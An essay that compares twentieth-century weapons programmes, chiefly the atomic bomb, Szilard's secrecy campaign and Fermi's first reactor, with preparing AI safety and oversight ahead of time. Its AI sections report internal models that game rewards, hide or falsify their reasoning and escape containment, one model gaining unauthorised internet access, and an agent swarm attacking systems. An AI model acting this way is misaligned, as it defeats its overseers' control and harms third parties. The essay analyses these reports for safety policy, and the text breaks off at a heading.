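# Lessons from weapons programmes for preparing AI safety and oversight in advance

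## What it means to prepare before a dangerous capability arrives

Preparing for a dangerous technology means working on ways to control it before it exists. People tried this several times in the twentieth century, mostly with weapons. Years before the first atomic bomb was built, physicists argued about whether to keep its principles secret. Engineers put coded locks inside nuclear weapons, seismologists learned to recognize an underground nuclear test from thousands of kilometres away, and biologists postponed some of their own experiments until they had agreed on safety rules. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) often argue from these cases, especially from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs.

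A dangerous capability is a new ability of a technology that could cause mass harm, such as setting off a nuclear explosion or, for an AI system, acting beyond human control. Past weapons programmes show whether people who foresaw such a capability built the means to control it in time, and they may hold lessons for AI. *Lessons from the development of the atomic bomb* (Ord, 2022) gives good reasons for starting with the bomb. Scientists knew from the outset how much it would matter, historians have studied it closely, and all five major powers of the Second World War tried to build one, so their routes can be compared. Ord also warns that AI is not itself a weapon and may well be built by companies rather than warring states. In his view, the history can inform work on AI, but AI may not follow the same course.

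### Where AI stands in December 2026

For most of the time that people have worried about advanced AI, the systems they worried about did not exist, but that has partly changed. On 24 November 2026, the news site Axios reported on a debate inside Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading AI companies. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, heard from more than two dozen sources that many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release the strongest internal models. These models are far more powerful than the public ones, and staff have found them difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some sources think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Another proposal is to keep future frontier models (the most capable general models at a given time) for internal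 use only.

Mills's sources gave two technical reasons for the trouble. First, developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things out and is rewarded for passing a test, and more capable models are better at getting the reward by cheating. Second, developers have relied on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, but the most advanced internal models now sometimes hide that reasoning or write a misleading version.

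The sources are anonymous, and employees' beliefs don't measure what the models can do. But the companies' conduct is consistent with those beliefs. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has put off the first stage of training its next model until at least January 2027, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no security incident prompted the decision. OpenAI delayed training in September after an internal model got around its safeguards and obtained internet access without permission. OpenAI told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

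Amodei (2026) wrote *We Must Pace the Frontier* after a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on their own over many steps, attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. He worries that within six to twelve months a more capable but no better behaved swarm could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers. He did not calculate this timescale, but even if the danger takes three times as long to arrive, a control measure that takes a decade to build would come too late.

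### Four kinds of preparation

"Preparing" covers at least four activities, and people who disagree about whether a past effort succeeded often have different ones in mind.

One way to prepare is to build technical safety devices that make the technology itself harder to misuse or less likely to go wrong. A nuclear example is the permissive action link, a coded lock that prevents anyone from arming a weapon without authorization. For AI, the nearest equivalents are methods of alignment (making a system pursue what its developers and users intend) and software that confines or monitors a model.

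Advance risk assessment means working out what could happen before anyone runs the experiment. Before the first atomic test, for example, physicists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. An assessment does not control the risk by itself, so its value depends on someone being willing to stop if it finds the experiment too dangerous.

Verification means checking that the parties to an agreement are keeping it. A ban on nuclear tests needs instruments that can distinguish a test from an earthquake, which take years of research to develop. For AI, Amodei proposes placing outside evaluators inside each company with access like that of employees, an idea he takes from bank supervision. He calls this the key step for making any promise to slow down verifiable.

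Agreements and institutions are the rules and the bodies that maintain them, such as treaties, licensing systems and review committees. They depend on the other three because governments are reluctant to sign what they cannot verify, and nobody can comply with a rule that requires a safety device until someone has invented the device.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and a slower pace at the frontier generally. All five are assessment, verification or rules, and none is a technical device. They would give people time, but somebody would still have to find out how to control the models. Amodei, who opposes a general pause, makes the same point when he argues for using the time well.

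### Four dates and a lag

Four dates are usually enough to judge whether people prepared "in time": when someone foresaw the danger, when a tool for controlling it was ready, when someone first demonstrated the capability, and when the tool came into general use. The lag is the time from the third date to the fourth, and it is negative if the tool was in general use before the capability was demonstrated.

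The date a safeguard is ready has to be kept separate from the date it comes into general use, as an invented case shows. In 1960 engineers warn that a planned type of chemical plant could explode. A shut-off valve that would prevent this passes its tests in 1966. The first such plant opens in 1970, and by 1978 nearly every operator has fitted the valve. The lag between the plant's arrival and general use of the valve is 1978 − 1970 = 8 years, because operators took twelve years to adopt a valve that already worked. Had they taken two, the lag would have been 1968 − 1970 = −2 years. An eight-year lag could also occur if nobody could get the valve to work until 1977. Shortening the lag would take persuasion or law in the first case and research in the second.

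In real cases, it can be unclear when a danger was first foreseen. H. G. Wells described atomic weapons in a novel in 1914, the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and physicists in several countries saw the possibility of a bomb in 1939. Depending on which of these counts as foresight, the world had thirty-one, twelve or six years' warning before the first atomic bombs in 1945. A reasonable rule is to count from the first time someone described the danger in enough technical detail for others to act on it, which excludes Wells.

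AI adds two difficulties. First, a nuclear test happens at a known moment, but the ability of an AI system to escape control may develop gradually, with incidents like the OpenAI swarm occurring partway through. Second, a tool can be ready and then stop working. Reading a model's written reasoning was a usable safeguard until models began to disguise it, so a tool should count as ready only if it works against the capability feared, rather than an earlier, weaker version.

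### Fission, critical mass and two kinds of bomb

Most of the cases concern nuclear weapons, and a little physics explains why some controls were feasible and others were not. When a neutron strikes the nucleus of a very heavy atom such as uranium, the nucleus can split into smaller ones and release energy. The German chemist Otto Hahn discovered this process, called fission, in December 1938. Ord notes that physicists had been splitting uranium since 1934 but thought they were making new, heavier elements.

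Each fission also releases two or three neutrons, which can split further nuclei in a chain reaction. The reaction's behaviour depends on *k*, the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies out. If *k* is exactly 1, it runs steadily, as in a power reactor. If *k* is above 1, it grows exponentially. With *k* = 2, a single fission leads after eighty doublings to 2⁸⁰, or about 10²⁴, which is the number of atoms in roughly half a kilogram of uranium. In a bomb, the eighty doublings take less than a millionth of a second. Nearly all the energy comes from the last few, so the bomb must hold together until then or it will fizzle.

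Some neutrons escape through the surface before they hit anything. A larger lump has less surface for its volume, so it loses a smaller share of them. The critical mass is the amount at which *k* reaches 1. It is about 50 kilograms for a bare sphere of nearly pure uranium-235, and less if a surrounding layer reflects neutrons back. A fission bomb keeps its fuel below the critical state, then very suddenly takes it past that state by firing one piece into another or by squeezing a ball of fuel with explosives.

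Getting the fuel was the expensive part. Only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, which splits easily. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically identical, and separating the two took about 60 per cent of the Manhattan Project's budget, by Ord's figures. The other route is to turn uranium-238 into plutonium in a reactor and extract the plutonium chemically. Both routes require uranium ore and large industrial plants, which inspectors can at least look for.

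A hydrogen bomb gets much of its energy from fusion, the joining of light nuclei. Fusion in a weapon needs a temperature of tens of millions of degrees, which a fission bomb supplies. Fusion fuel has no critical mass, so a designer can keep adding more, and the weapon's power has no obvious limit. The Hiroshima bomb had the force of about 15,000 tons of TNT, while the first full hydrogen device, in 1952, had the force of about 10 million tons. This increase is large enough to treat the hydrogen bomb as a separate dangerous capability with its own dates.

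| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| December 1938 | Hahn discovers fission in uranium |
| April 1939 | Physicists in Paris publish evidence that fission releases enough neutrons for a chain reaction |
| August 1939 | Albert Einstein signs a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build atomic bombs |
| December 1942 | The first nuclear reactor starts up, in Chicago |
| July 1945 | The United States tests a fission bomb in New Mexico, and bombs Hiroshima and Nagasaki the next month |
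| June 1946 | The United States proposes international control of atomic energy at the United Nations |
| August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first fission bomb |
| November 1952 | The United States tests its first full hydrogen device |
| October 1958 | Talks on a nuclear test ban open in Geneva |
| August 1963 | The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain sign a ban on all but underground tests |

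### Has early action ever worked?

The atomic bomb took six and a half years from the discovery of fission. AI safety researchers in the 2010s were trying to prepare further ahead, and some of them looked for precedents. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, began with how governments had handled comparable problems. For MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (2013), Jonah Sinick looked at several possible precedents for artificial general intelligence (AGI) and found most of them a poor match. Smallpox, for example, had existed for millennia before the campaign to eradicate it. The 2008 financial crisis was a closer match. Senior American officials had dismissed a warning about excessive borrowing, and no agency was responsible for some of the risks. Sinick saw this as a small reason for concern about AI, based on one book about the crisis.

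A narrower question followed. Alexander Berger of the charity evaluator GiveWell had explained what made AI safety work look unpromising to him, and Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, turned his doubts into six criteria. The research group AI Impacts then used them to search for similar efforts in the past:

- Novelty: the predicted event is relatively unlike earlier problems.
- Low scientific concern: highly credentialed scientists are not very worried.
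- Complex prediction: the forecast takes more reasoning than, say, the basic physics of climate change.
- Specificity of solution: the response is of little use if the problem never arrives.
- Low feedback: the effort is a single attempt, with few chances to learn whether it is working.
- Early action: work begins fifteen years or more before the expected date of the event.

Very few successful efforts seem to have these features. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016) points out that successes could be rare because such efforts fail or because hardly anyone makes them. If, for example, each effort had a one-in-three chance of success and history contained only three independent efforts, all three would fail about 30 per cent of the time, since (2/3)³ ≈ 0.30. Having no successes would then be weak evidence that such work, including work on AI safety, is hopeless.

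AI Impacts found only four cases that fit relatively well, all about the atomic bomb: Wells's novel and three efforts involving Szilard between 1934 and 1940. The novel is a doubtful case because Wells may not have meant it to prevent anything. AI Impacts judged how well the cases fit, not whether they worked. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises Grace's research, says Szilard had some success at keeping research secret but achieved little with his patent. Because all four cases concern the same danger and three involve the same man, they are close to a single example.

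Grace also applied the criteria to the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on safety rules for combining DNA from different organisms. The risk was fairly new and hard to reason about, and there were few safe ways to get feedback on it. But eminent scientists led the effort, and they were responding to experiments already planned, so it does not count as an example of early action.

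It may be the better comparison now. The six criteria describe AI safety work as it looked around 2015. By late 2026 the heads of leading AI companies are asking for limits, the danger they describe is months or a few years off, and researchers have real systems to study. Amodei regards the last point as decisive. He argues that slowing down in 2023 made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach anyone much about dangerous ones, whereas today's are "an almost endless gold mine of insight". That is a fair argument about alignment research, which needs something to experiment on, but it is much weaker for inspection methods, treaties and regulators. That work tends to take years, and much of it could have started without a dangerous model to study.

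## Secrecy and the race to the first atomic bomb, 1933–1949

Leo Szilard began trying to control nuclear weapons five years before anyone discovered fission, the process they depend on. He conceived of the chain reaction in 1933, soon after arriving in England as a refugee from the Nazis, but did not know which element, if any, would sustain one. In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart (1976) used interviews and the physicists' letters and cables to reconstruct what followed.

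### The patent and the pact

In 1934 Szilard applied for a patent on the chain reaction. The War Office declined to keep it secret, but the Admiralty agreed to do so in 1936, after he warned of bombs thousands of times more powerful than ordinary ones. In the meantime he had sent the head of physics at Oxford a plan under which nuclear physicists in Britain, America and one or two other countries would share dangerous results only with each other. He predicted many people would think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late". Britain's leading physicists thought his chain reaction unworkable, suspected he wanted money from the patent, and disliked secrecy in science on principle.

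Skeptics were right to doubt the physics in Leo Szilard's patent on the nuclear chain reaction. In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, points out that the patent assumed a process nobody had observed and that many of Szilard's other ideas about it were wrong. He also doubts that Szilard meant the patent to hold the Germans back. A military patent forced officials to read about the idea, and Szilard hoped they would then pay for research, but they didn't.

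Szilard heard about fission in New York in January 1939. He had been thinking about chain reactions for five years, and he saw at once that the key question was how many neutrons each fission releases. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on the question secret. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious. Fermi considered a chain reaction unlikely and wanted to play down the possibility, while Szilard wanted to assume it would happen and take precautions.

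On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, whose group he rightly suspected of working on the same problem, and said he might cable later to propose withholding results. Weeks passed without a cable, and Fermi, who wrote to Paris two days after Szilard, didn't mention secrecy. The French therefore published their evidence that fission releases neutrons, which appeared in *Nature* on 18 March. The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing and had sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and his fellow Hungarian Edward Teller persuaded Fermi to have the journal delay publishing them.

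While the crucial number was still unpublished, Szilard's friends put together a pact in about two weeks. Authors would still submit papers to journals, to secure credit for their discoveries, but the journals would not print them until it seemed safe. Manuscripts would circulate among laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark. Two prominent British physicists promised support. A group in Washington agreed to hold back its results, and the organizers brought in the editor of the *Physical Review*. Niels Bohr, visiting from Copenhagen, doubted that the pact would work but cooperated.

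Joliot-Curie's group refused, for several reasons. He believed in open science. His team hoped to develop nuclear power and needed recognition for its work to raise money. As far as they could tell, the request came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia physics department, and the group doubted that everyone would comply. They had also seen a news report which wrongly implied that the Washington group had already announced their discovery. Finally, they thought a bomb was many years away, which was true of the only kind anyone had yet imagined, one that needed tons of natural uranium.

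Their second paper, published on 22 April, estimated that each fission released three to four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). The estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible, and physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments. By Ord's account, the Germans held a secret meeting on fission on 29 April, and a project at the war office followed immediately. The pact failed because it needed every capable laboratory to join, and one refused.

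### Self-censorship in 1940

Persuasion had failed to stop scientists from publishing on fission, but those in Britain, France and Germany stopped when war broke out in September 1939. Americans continued because the United States was still neutral. Szilard withheld a paper in which he calculated that a reactor would probably work, and proposed paying young physicists for the publications they gave up. In April 1940 an admiral told him that the scientists could censor themselves if they wished, but the government would do nothing.

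Two of the results that Szilard then managed to suppress could have mattered a great deal. One concerned the moderator, the material that a reactor running on natural uranium needs to slow neutrons down so that they split uranium-235 more readily. Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so graphite, a form of carbon, might serve. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the measurement secret, but he gave way when George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist, asked as well.

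The other was a paper that Louis Turner of Princeton sent to Szilard in late May. In it, Turner worked out in theory how a reactor could make plutonium, which nobody had yet isolated. He saw this only as a way to get energy from the common kind of uranium, but Szilard realized it could also be used to make a bomb without separating uranium-235. Turner agreed to delay publication.

Weeks later, on 15 June, the *Physical Review* printed a paper by two Berkeley scientists describing the first step of the process Turner had predicted. They hadn't noticed the connection with bombs. The protests that followed helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, who had begun writing to journal editors proposing that a committee review every paper on fission before publication. Within a few weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, without any law or government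 order.

### What the secrets were worth

In her 2015 case study of Szilard, Katja Grace concluded, according to MIRI's summary, that he had made several important and correct predictions and that his secrecy campaign probably slowed the German project "in expectation", meaning on average across the ways events might have gone. The campaign may have made little difference in the end, because the Germans fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

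Turner's is the easier of the two withheld results to assess. Ord reports that German scientists independently worked out the use of plutonium in July 1940, two months after Turner wrote to Szilard. Withholding the paper therefore kept the idea from Germany for a couple of months at most.

Keeping the graphite figure secret is the better candidate for a real success. Germany never got a reactor to run. Its physicists relied on heavy water, a scarce moderator from a single plant in Norway, and the Allies attacked the supply repeatedly. *An Early History of Heavy Water* describes the last of these attacks, in February 1944, when saboteurs sank the ferry carrying the remaining stock to Germany. In the usual account, which *Piles of piles (2020)* repeats, the physicist Walther Bothe measured graphite wrongly in January 1941, and the Germans gave up on it as a moderator. Weart thinks that Fermi's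 figure could have changed the direction of their work and conceivably the course of the war.

Ord also thinks that the secrecy probably pushed Germany towards heavy water, but he reports some evidence against this view. Soviet physicists published accurate data on graphite in the *Physical Review* in 1940, and the Germans seem not to have noticed. (The Soviets didn't use the data either. They considered only a uniform mixture of uranium and carbon, which needs enriched uranium, whereas Szilard and Fermi had realized that separate lumps of uranium arranged within the carbon would work better.) The Germans' failure to notice the Soviet data isn't decisive, because they might have paid more attention to a paper by Fermi, who had just won a Nobel Prize.

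Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, give a stronger reason for doubt. They went back to the German reports and found that the main problem was boron. Millibarns measure how readily a nucleus absorbs neutrons. Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading theorist, had predicted 3 millibarns for pure carbon, and a colleague calculated that a graphite reactor could work at up to 7.8. Bothe measured 9.2 for graphite from Siemens, the purest that Germany made in quantity. To measure the contribution from impurities, he burned a sample and tested the ash. The ash accounted for only 1.7, so he attributed the remaining 7.5, give or take 1, to the carbon itself. But boron escapes as vapour when graphite burns, so the ash had lost most of it. According to Park and colleagues' figures, a boron atom captures roughly 200,000 times as many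 neutrons as a carbon atom, so five boron atoms per million are enough to double the absorption. The Siemens graphite had about seven per million.

Wilhelm Hanle, a physicist in Göttingen, had found the boron in the graphite by April 1941. The German army knew about it when it reviewed the project in February 1942, but rejected graphite anyway because it thought nobody could make a purer kind. Siemens had used imported American petroleum coke, the cleanest raw material, until the supply stopped in January 1940, and German steelmakers badly needed what coke there was. The Americans also nearly gave up on graphite, but then discovered that coke from one Pennsylvania oil company contained very little boron.

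Fermi's secret figure of 3.0 millibarns was close to the modern value of 3.2, but Park and colleagues think he reached it through errors in his experiment, and a repeat in 1942 gave 4.9. If he had published it, the Germans would have learned that pure carbon was a good moderator, which Heisenberg had already predicted. This might have encouraged them to keep looking for cleaner graphite, but they would still have lacked the coke to make it. Szilard's secrecy probably played at most a small part in the German failure.

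Secrecy was in place years before the first atomic bomb, but it made little difference to Germany and did not stop the Soviet Union, so a tool can be ready early and still fail. April 1939 is a better date than 1934 for when people foresaw the danger, because the 1934 patent was too speculative for anyone to act on. British, French and German scientists stopped publishing that autumn, and Breit's committee made censorship workable in America in June 1940. The tool was therefore ready and in general use in 1940. The first bomb exploded in 1945, which gives a lag of 1940 − 1945 = −5 years.

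### The race with Germany

While Szilard was hiding results from Germany, he was also urging the United States to build the bomb first. He helped write the letter of August 1939 in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt, who then set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium. The committee paid for modest experiments, and by 1941 the Americans thought a bomb would probably take too much effort. A British committee had concluded that the United States could build one and sent its findings, known as the MAUD report, to Washington, but the head of the uranium committee filed them away without showing them to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew over to find out why nobody had replied and spent the visit persuading influential Americans. Large-scale work began in late 1942. Wellerstein told Grace that he doubts Einstein's letter had much effect,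 though many popular accounts begin the Manhattan Project with it. He thinks the timetable would have been much the same without it, and Grace's case study likewise found that the uranium committee did not cause the later acceleration.

The fear behind the letter was reasonable at the time, because Germans had discovered fission and Heisenberg had stayed in Germany. HistoryNet notes that the Germans also quickly repaired the Norwegian heavy-water plant after a raid, which suggested they had an important use for it. Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn’t a German bomb?*, adds that the scientists who pressed hardest for a bomb were European émigrés of Jewish descent, who had more reason than most to fear a Nazi one.

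The German project lost its priority early in 1942. After the Soviet counter-attack outside Moscow in December 1941, Germany faced a long war, and the army would only support research that promised results in the foreseeable future. The army concluded in a review of 28 February 1942 that nuclear work would not be immediately decisive, and it handed the project to a civilian ministry. Even so, in April the German physicists built an experimental pile that produced more neutrons than it consumed, three months before the Americans did. Heisenberg later recognized this as the moment when they could have argued for a much larger programme, Ord writes, but they didn't, and an accident then wrecked their prototype.

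The American programme got top priority and a new head, General Leslie Groves, in September 1942, about seven months after the German army had given up control of Germany's nuclear research. By Ord's figures, more than 99 per cent of American spending up to August 1945 came after that date. The Allies only found out how far the German programme had got in November 1944, when Alsos, a scientific intelligence mission, reached Strasbourg and seized the papers of German physicists there. According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*, the mission's scientific chief, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon. This was thirty-three months after the German army's review and eight months before the first American test.

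Byers (2002), in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb*, writes that the fear of a German bomb was already fading in 1943 and that many project scientists had begun to worry about the post-war world. Work continued, and by then there were other reasons to finish. The country was still fighting Japan, and some officials wanted to impress the Soviet Union. The money spent was another reason. James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, told Szilard that Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, once he knew that Germany had no bomb, but hardly anyone followed him.

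Daniel Ellsberg saw this as part of a pattern. In the late 1950s he worked on nuclear war planning at the RAND Corporation, an institute that advised the US Air Force. Secret estimates at the time predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles, far more than America. In 1961 new intelligence showed that it had four, while America had about forty. In his memoir, *The Doomsday Machine*, Ellsberg describes how he and his colleagues had worked seventy-hour weeks against a threat that did not exist, and compares them with the scientists who had believed they were racing Hitler. Szilard had become uneasy much earlier. When the Chicago reactor started up in December 1942, he told Fermi that the day would go down as a black day in human history. In July 1945 he and sixty-nine colleagues petitioned President Truman to consider, before using the bomb, the risk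 of starting an arms race. Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing if he had known that the Germans would fail to build a bomb.

If they were right, a country that races an opponent who isn't racing does harm mostly by getting the weapon years sooner, which leaves the rest of the world less time to agree on what to do about it. Without the war, few governments would have spent so much on an uncertain weapon, and the bomb might not have come until the 1950s, possibly after Stalin's death.

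Ord replies that the scientists should be judged on what they could know. Germany had given the work political support sooner than America had, and it could have afforded a bomb, since it spent more on its V-2 rockets than the Manhattan Project cost. Otto Frisch, a physicist whose memorandum with Rudolf Peierls started the British programme, explained that the idea was fairly obvious and that some Germans had very probably had it too. Ord grants that signs of American work slightly accelerated the German project and so probably raised the chance of the German bomb that people feared. He still considers racing a reasonable way to keep Hitler from being the only one with a bomb.

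Ord is convincing about the decision to start, but how little the Allies did to check whether they were still in a race is much harder to defend. They made great efforts to sabotage the German heavy water, yet Ord is surprised to find almost no spying on the German programme before 1944. Some information may have been available. The abstract of a talk, *Did the Allies Know in 1942 About Nazi Germany's Poor Prospects*, discusses a claim that a British agent named Paul Rosbaud reported the German decision during the war, though the evidence for it is thin. Good intelligence would have cost little compared with the project. It might not have stopped anyone, though, since the project continued when the intelligence finally came.

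### Soviet spies

The Soviet Union gained the most from the American sprint. Its own programme was small and short of uranium during the war, but it had networks of agents among communists and sympathizers in Britain and America, and it seldom had to pay for atomic secrets. Recruiters found that appeals to the good of the world worked better than money, and until 1945 the spies were helping an ally. One Soviet estimate was that they supplied 10,000 typewritten pages.

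Ord's account gives enough dates to work out how long some of the main secrets lasted. In several cases he is not certain which agent was responsible.

| Secret | Known in Britain or America | Reached the Soviet Union | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A uranium bomb is feasible (the MAUD report) | July 1941 | September 1941, through John Cairncross, a British official | 2 months |
| A reactor can run on natural uranium | December 1942, when the Chicago reactor started | March 1943, probably through Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist in the British programme | 3 months |
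| Plutonium from a reactor could fuel a bomb | May 1940 | March 1943, probably through Fuchs | 34 months |
| Full details of the plutonium bomb | July 1945, when it was tested | October 1945, through Fuchs | 3 months |

Theodore Hall, a young American physicist at Los Alamos, described the plutonium bomb to the Soviets in October 1944, nine months before the Trinity test.

Some secrets got out without any spies. Soviet physicists guessed that America was working on a bomb when the names of its best-known nuclear scientists disappeared from the journals. The biggest secret was that a bomb could work at all, and the bombing of Hiroshima revealed it to everyone. After the war, the US government published the Smyth Report, an official account meant to set the limits of what scientists could discuss. The first version included a sentence about how by-products can choke a reactor, which censors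 removed from the second. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and realised that the deleted sentence was important.

Most estimates put the time the Soviet bomb programme saved through espionage at one to two years. The first Soviet test came in August 1949, forty-nine months after the American one. On those estimates, the gap would have been sixty-one to seventy-three months without spies, so a few agents cut the American lead by between a fifth and a third. Most of the lead survived because the Soviets still had to find uranium and build reactors and chemical plants.

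### Can safety research wait?

For Ord the spying has a direct lesson for AI. Some people have suggested building more powerful systems first and working out safety and control shortly before those systems reach strong general intelligence. He thinks this plan would fail, for reasons that can be set out as four premises:

1. A developer that leaves safety until the end must hold back a nearly finished system while it learns to control it.
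2. It can only afford to do this for as long as its lead time, meaning how far it is ahead of its nearest rival. After that, a rival who may not have done the work gets there first.
3. The key ideas will reach rivals within about two months to two years, even if the developer's security is as good as that of Los Alamos.
4. Rivals who have the ideas will soon have the system.

It follows that developers have to do the safety research alongside the research that makes AI more capable.

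Suppose learning to control a system takes 18 months of work at the present pace. Any of that work that doesn't fit into the lead at the end has to be done earlier. The last column of the table shows the case where AI systems do much of the late research and make it three times as fast, while the lead stays the same.

| Lead time | Work needed beforehand | Work needed beforehand if late research is three times as fast |
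| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 months | 16 months | 12 months |
| 12 months | 6 months | none |
| 24 months | none | none |

The developer could leave everything until the end with a two-year lead and still have six months to spare. Ord's conclusion therefore depends on where the true figure lies in his range.

His third premise comes from the Soviet case, though he acknowledges that the Soviets had unusually good spies and that no other country did nearly as well. But leads can be short without any spying. After the discovery of fission, Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer all saw the possibility of a chain reaction within about a week of each other. The fourth premise is weaker because it was false for the atomic bomb. The Soviets had the full details of the plutonium bomb three months after the American test but needed almost four more years to explode a copy. AI developers also need something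 scarce and expensive, in their case chips, so an idea alone won't let a rival catch up immediately. However, Fuchs could not give the Soviets the plants needed to make plutonium, whereas a thief who copied the files of a finished AI model would have the system itself and would only need enough chips to run it.

There is a good case for doing safety research late. Early researchers have to guess what the dangerous systems will be like, and Szilard's years of work before 1939 show how wrong such guesses can be. He was looking for the wrong kind of reaction and had not yet got to uranium when others discovered fission. Later researchers can experiment on the actual systems, which is the advantage Amodei sees in today's models. They may also have far more help if AI systems can do most of the research. On this view, an hour of safety work in the final months could be worth many hours done years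 earlier.

Szilard's case also supports early work. His patent was useless, but because he had spent five years on the problem, he knew which question to ask within days of hearing about fission. He began organizing while most physicists were still sceptical. Early work may be most valuable for teaching people what to do when the evidence arrives.

AI will help with late safety work only to the extent that it speeds up safety research more than it speeds up rivals, who will have AI too. If it makes both three times as fast, a 12-month lead shrinks to four months, in which the developer can do 12 months' worth of safety research, the same amount as without AI. The developer would also be relying on systems it had not yet learned to control to tell it how to control them. That is less of a worry for results that people can check easily, such as a proof or a bug found in monitoring software,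 than for a judgement that a new model is safe.

### How long the leads are in 2026

The best public evidence on lead times comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days each major open model came out after a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights became public on 4 November 2026. By 3 December, with no better open model available, the gap had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, an American open model, was 175 days behind at its release. Earlier flagship open models ranged from 71 days behind for Meta's Llama 3.1 to 130 for DeepSeek-R1.

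Other measurements give similar or somewhat longer gaps. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on seventeen benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months where the test questions are public, but eight to ten months where they are private. The private tests are probably the better guide, since developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not. Even ten months is well short of the two-year gap at which safety work could wait.

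These figures could overstate or understate the lead that matters. A leading company's nearest rival is often another company with closed models, and that rival may be only weeks behind. But Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and the strongest internal systems at Anthropic and OpenAI are reportedly far ahead of their public ones. A company that keeps a model private for six months is six months further ahead than its public releases suggest, unless its rivals are doing the same. Outsiders can't tell whether they are, and the companies may not know this about each other either, which puts them in roughly the same position as the Allies in 1943.

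With a four-month lead, the developer in the example would have to do 14 of its 18 months of safety work beforehand. On these numbers, Ord is right that the work can't wait. But some of it can't be done early because it requires experiments on the dangerous system itself. If that part takes six months, a four-month lead is too short however well the developer has prepared, and rivals would have to agree to slow down by two months as well.

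## Checking for runaway reactions before the first reactor and the first bomb test

Some safety experiments can only be done on the dangerous system itself. The physicists who built the first nuclear reactor, in a rackets court at the University of Chicago, found a way to run such experiments while the reactor was still too weak to hurt anyone. This is the clearest case in the weapons programmes of people having the controls before they had the capability.

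### How Fermi's team approached the critical point

The reactor, called a pile, was a stack of about 350 tonnes of graphite with lumps of uranium and uranium oxide spaced through it. Rods of cadmium, a metal that readily absorbs neutrons, ran through slots in the stack, and pushing them in lowered *k*, the number of new fissions per fission. Two members of Frédéric Joliot-Curie's laboratory in Paris had already warned in *Nature* in May 1939 that a large mass of uranium might explode once a chain reaction started, and had suggested cadmium as a remedy.

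As the pile grew, the team needed to know how close it was to the critical point, where *k* reaches 1. A few uranium nuclei always split on their own, so the pile always contained some neutrons. If each generation of neutrons is *k* times as large as the last, one neutron leads to 1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … = 1/(1 − *k*) neutrons altogether. That makes 10 neutrons at *k* = 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. A plot of the inverse of the neutron count against the number of layers therefore falls towards zero, and reaches it at the layer where the pile will go critical.

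The US government's official account, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, describes neutron counts taken throughout construction so that the pile would not reach critical size by accident. Earlier experiments had underestimated *k*, so the pile was ready to run sooner than forecast, when it was only partly complete. The team learned this from the counts in time to prevent an accident.

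On 2 December 1942 Enrico Fermi used the same approach with the last cadmium rod, which George Weil pulled out a little at a time. After each pull the count rose and levelled off, which meant that *k* was still below 1, and Fermi compared the new level with his slide-rule prediction before having Weil pull the rod out further. Late in the morning an automatic safety rod shot into the pile because someone had set its trigger too low, and Fermi sent everyone to lunch. That afternoon, by the Nuclear Museum's account, he had Weil pull the rod out another 12 inches and told Arthur Compton, the head of the laboratory, that the reaction would now sustain itself. This time the count kept rising. The pile reached a *k* of 1.0006 and a power of half a watt.

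Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne's Nuclear Science and Technology Legacy* describes two backups. The physicist Walter Zinn operated by hand an emergency rod that was tied to the balcony rail. His colleague Norman Hilberry, who later said he "felt silly as hell", stood ready with an axe to cut the rope of a safety rod.

### Why delayed neutrons gave the operators time

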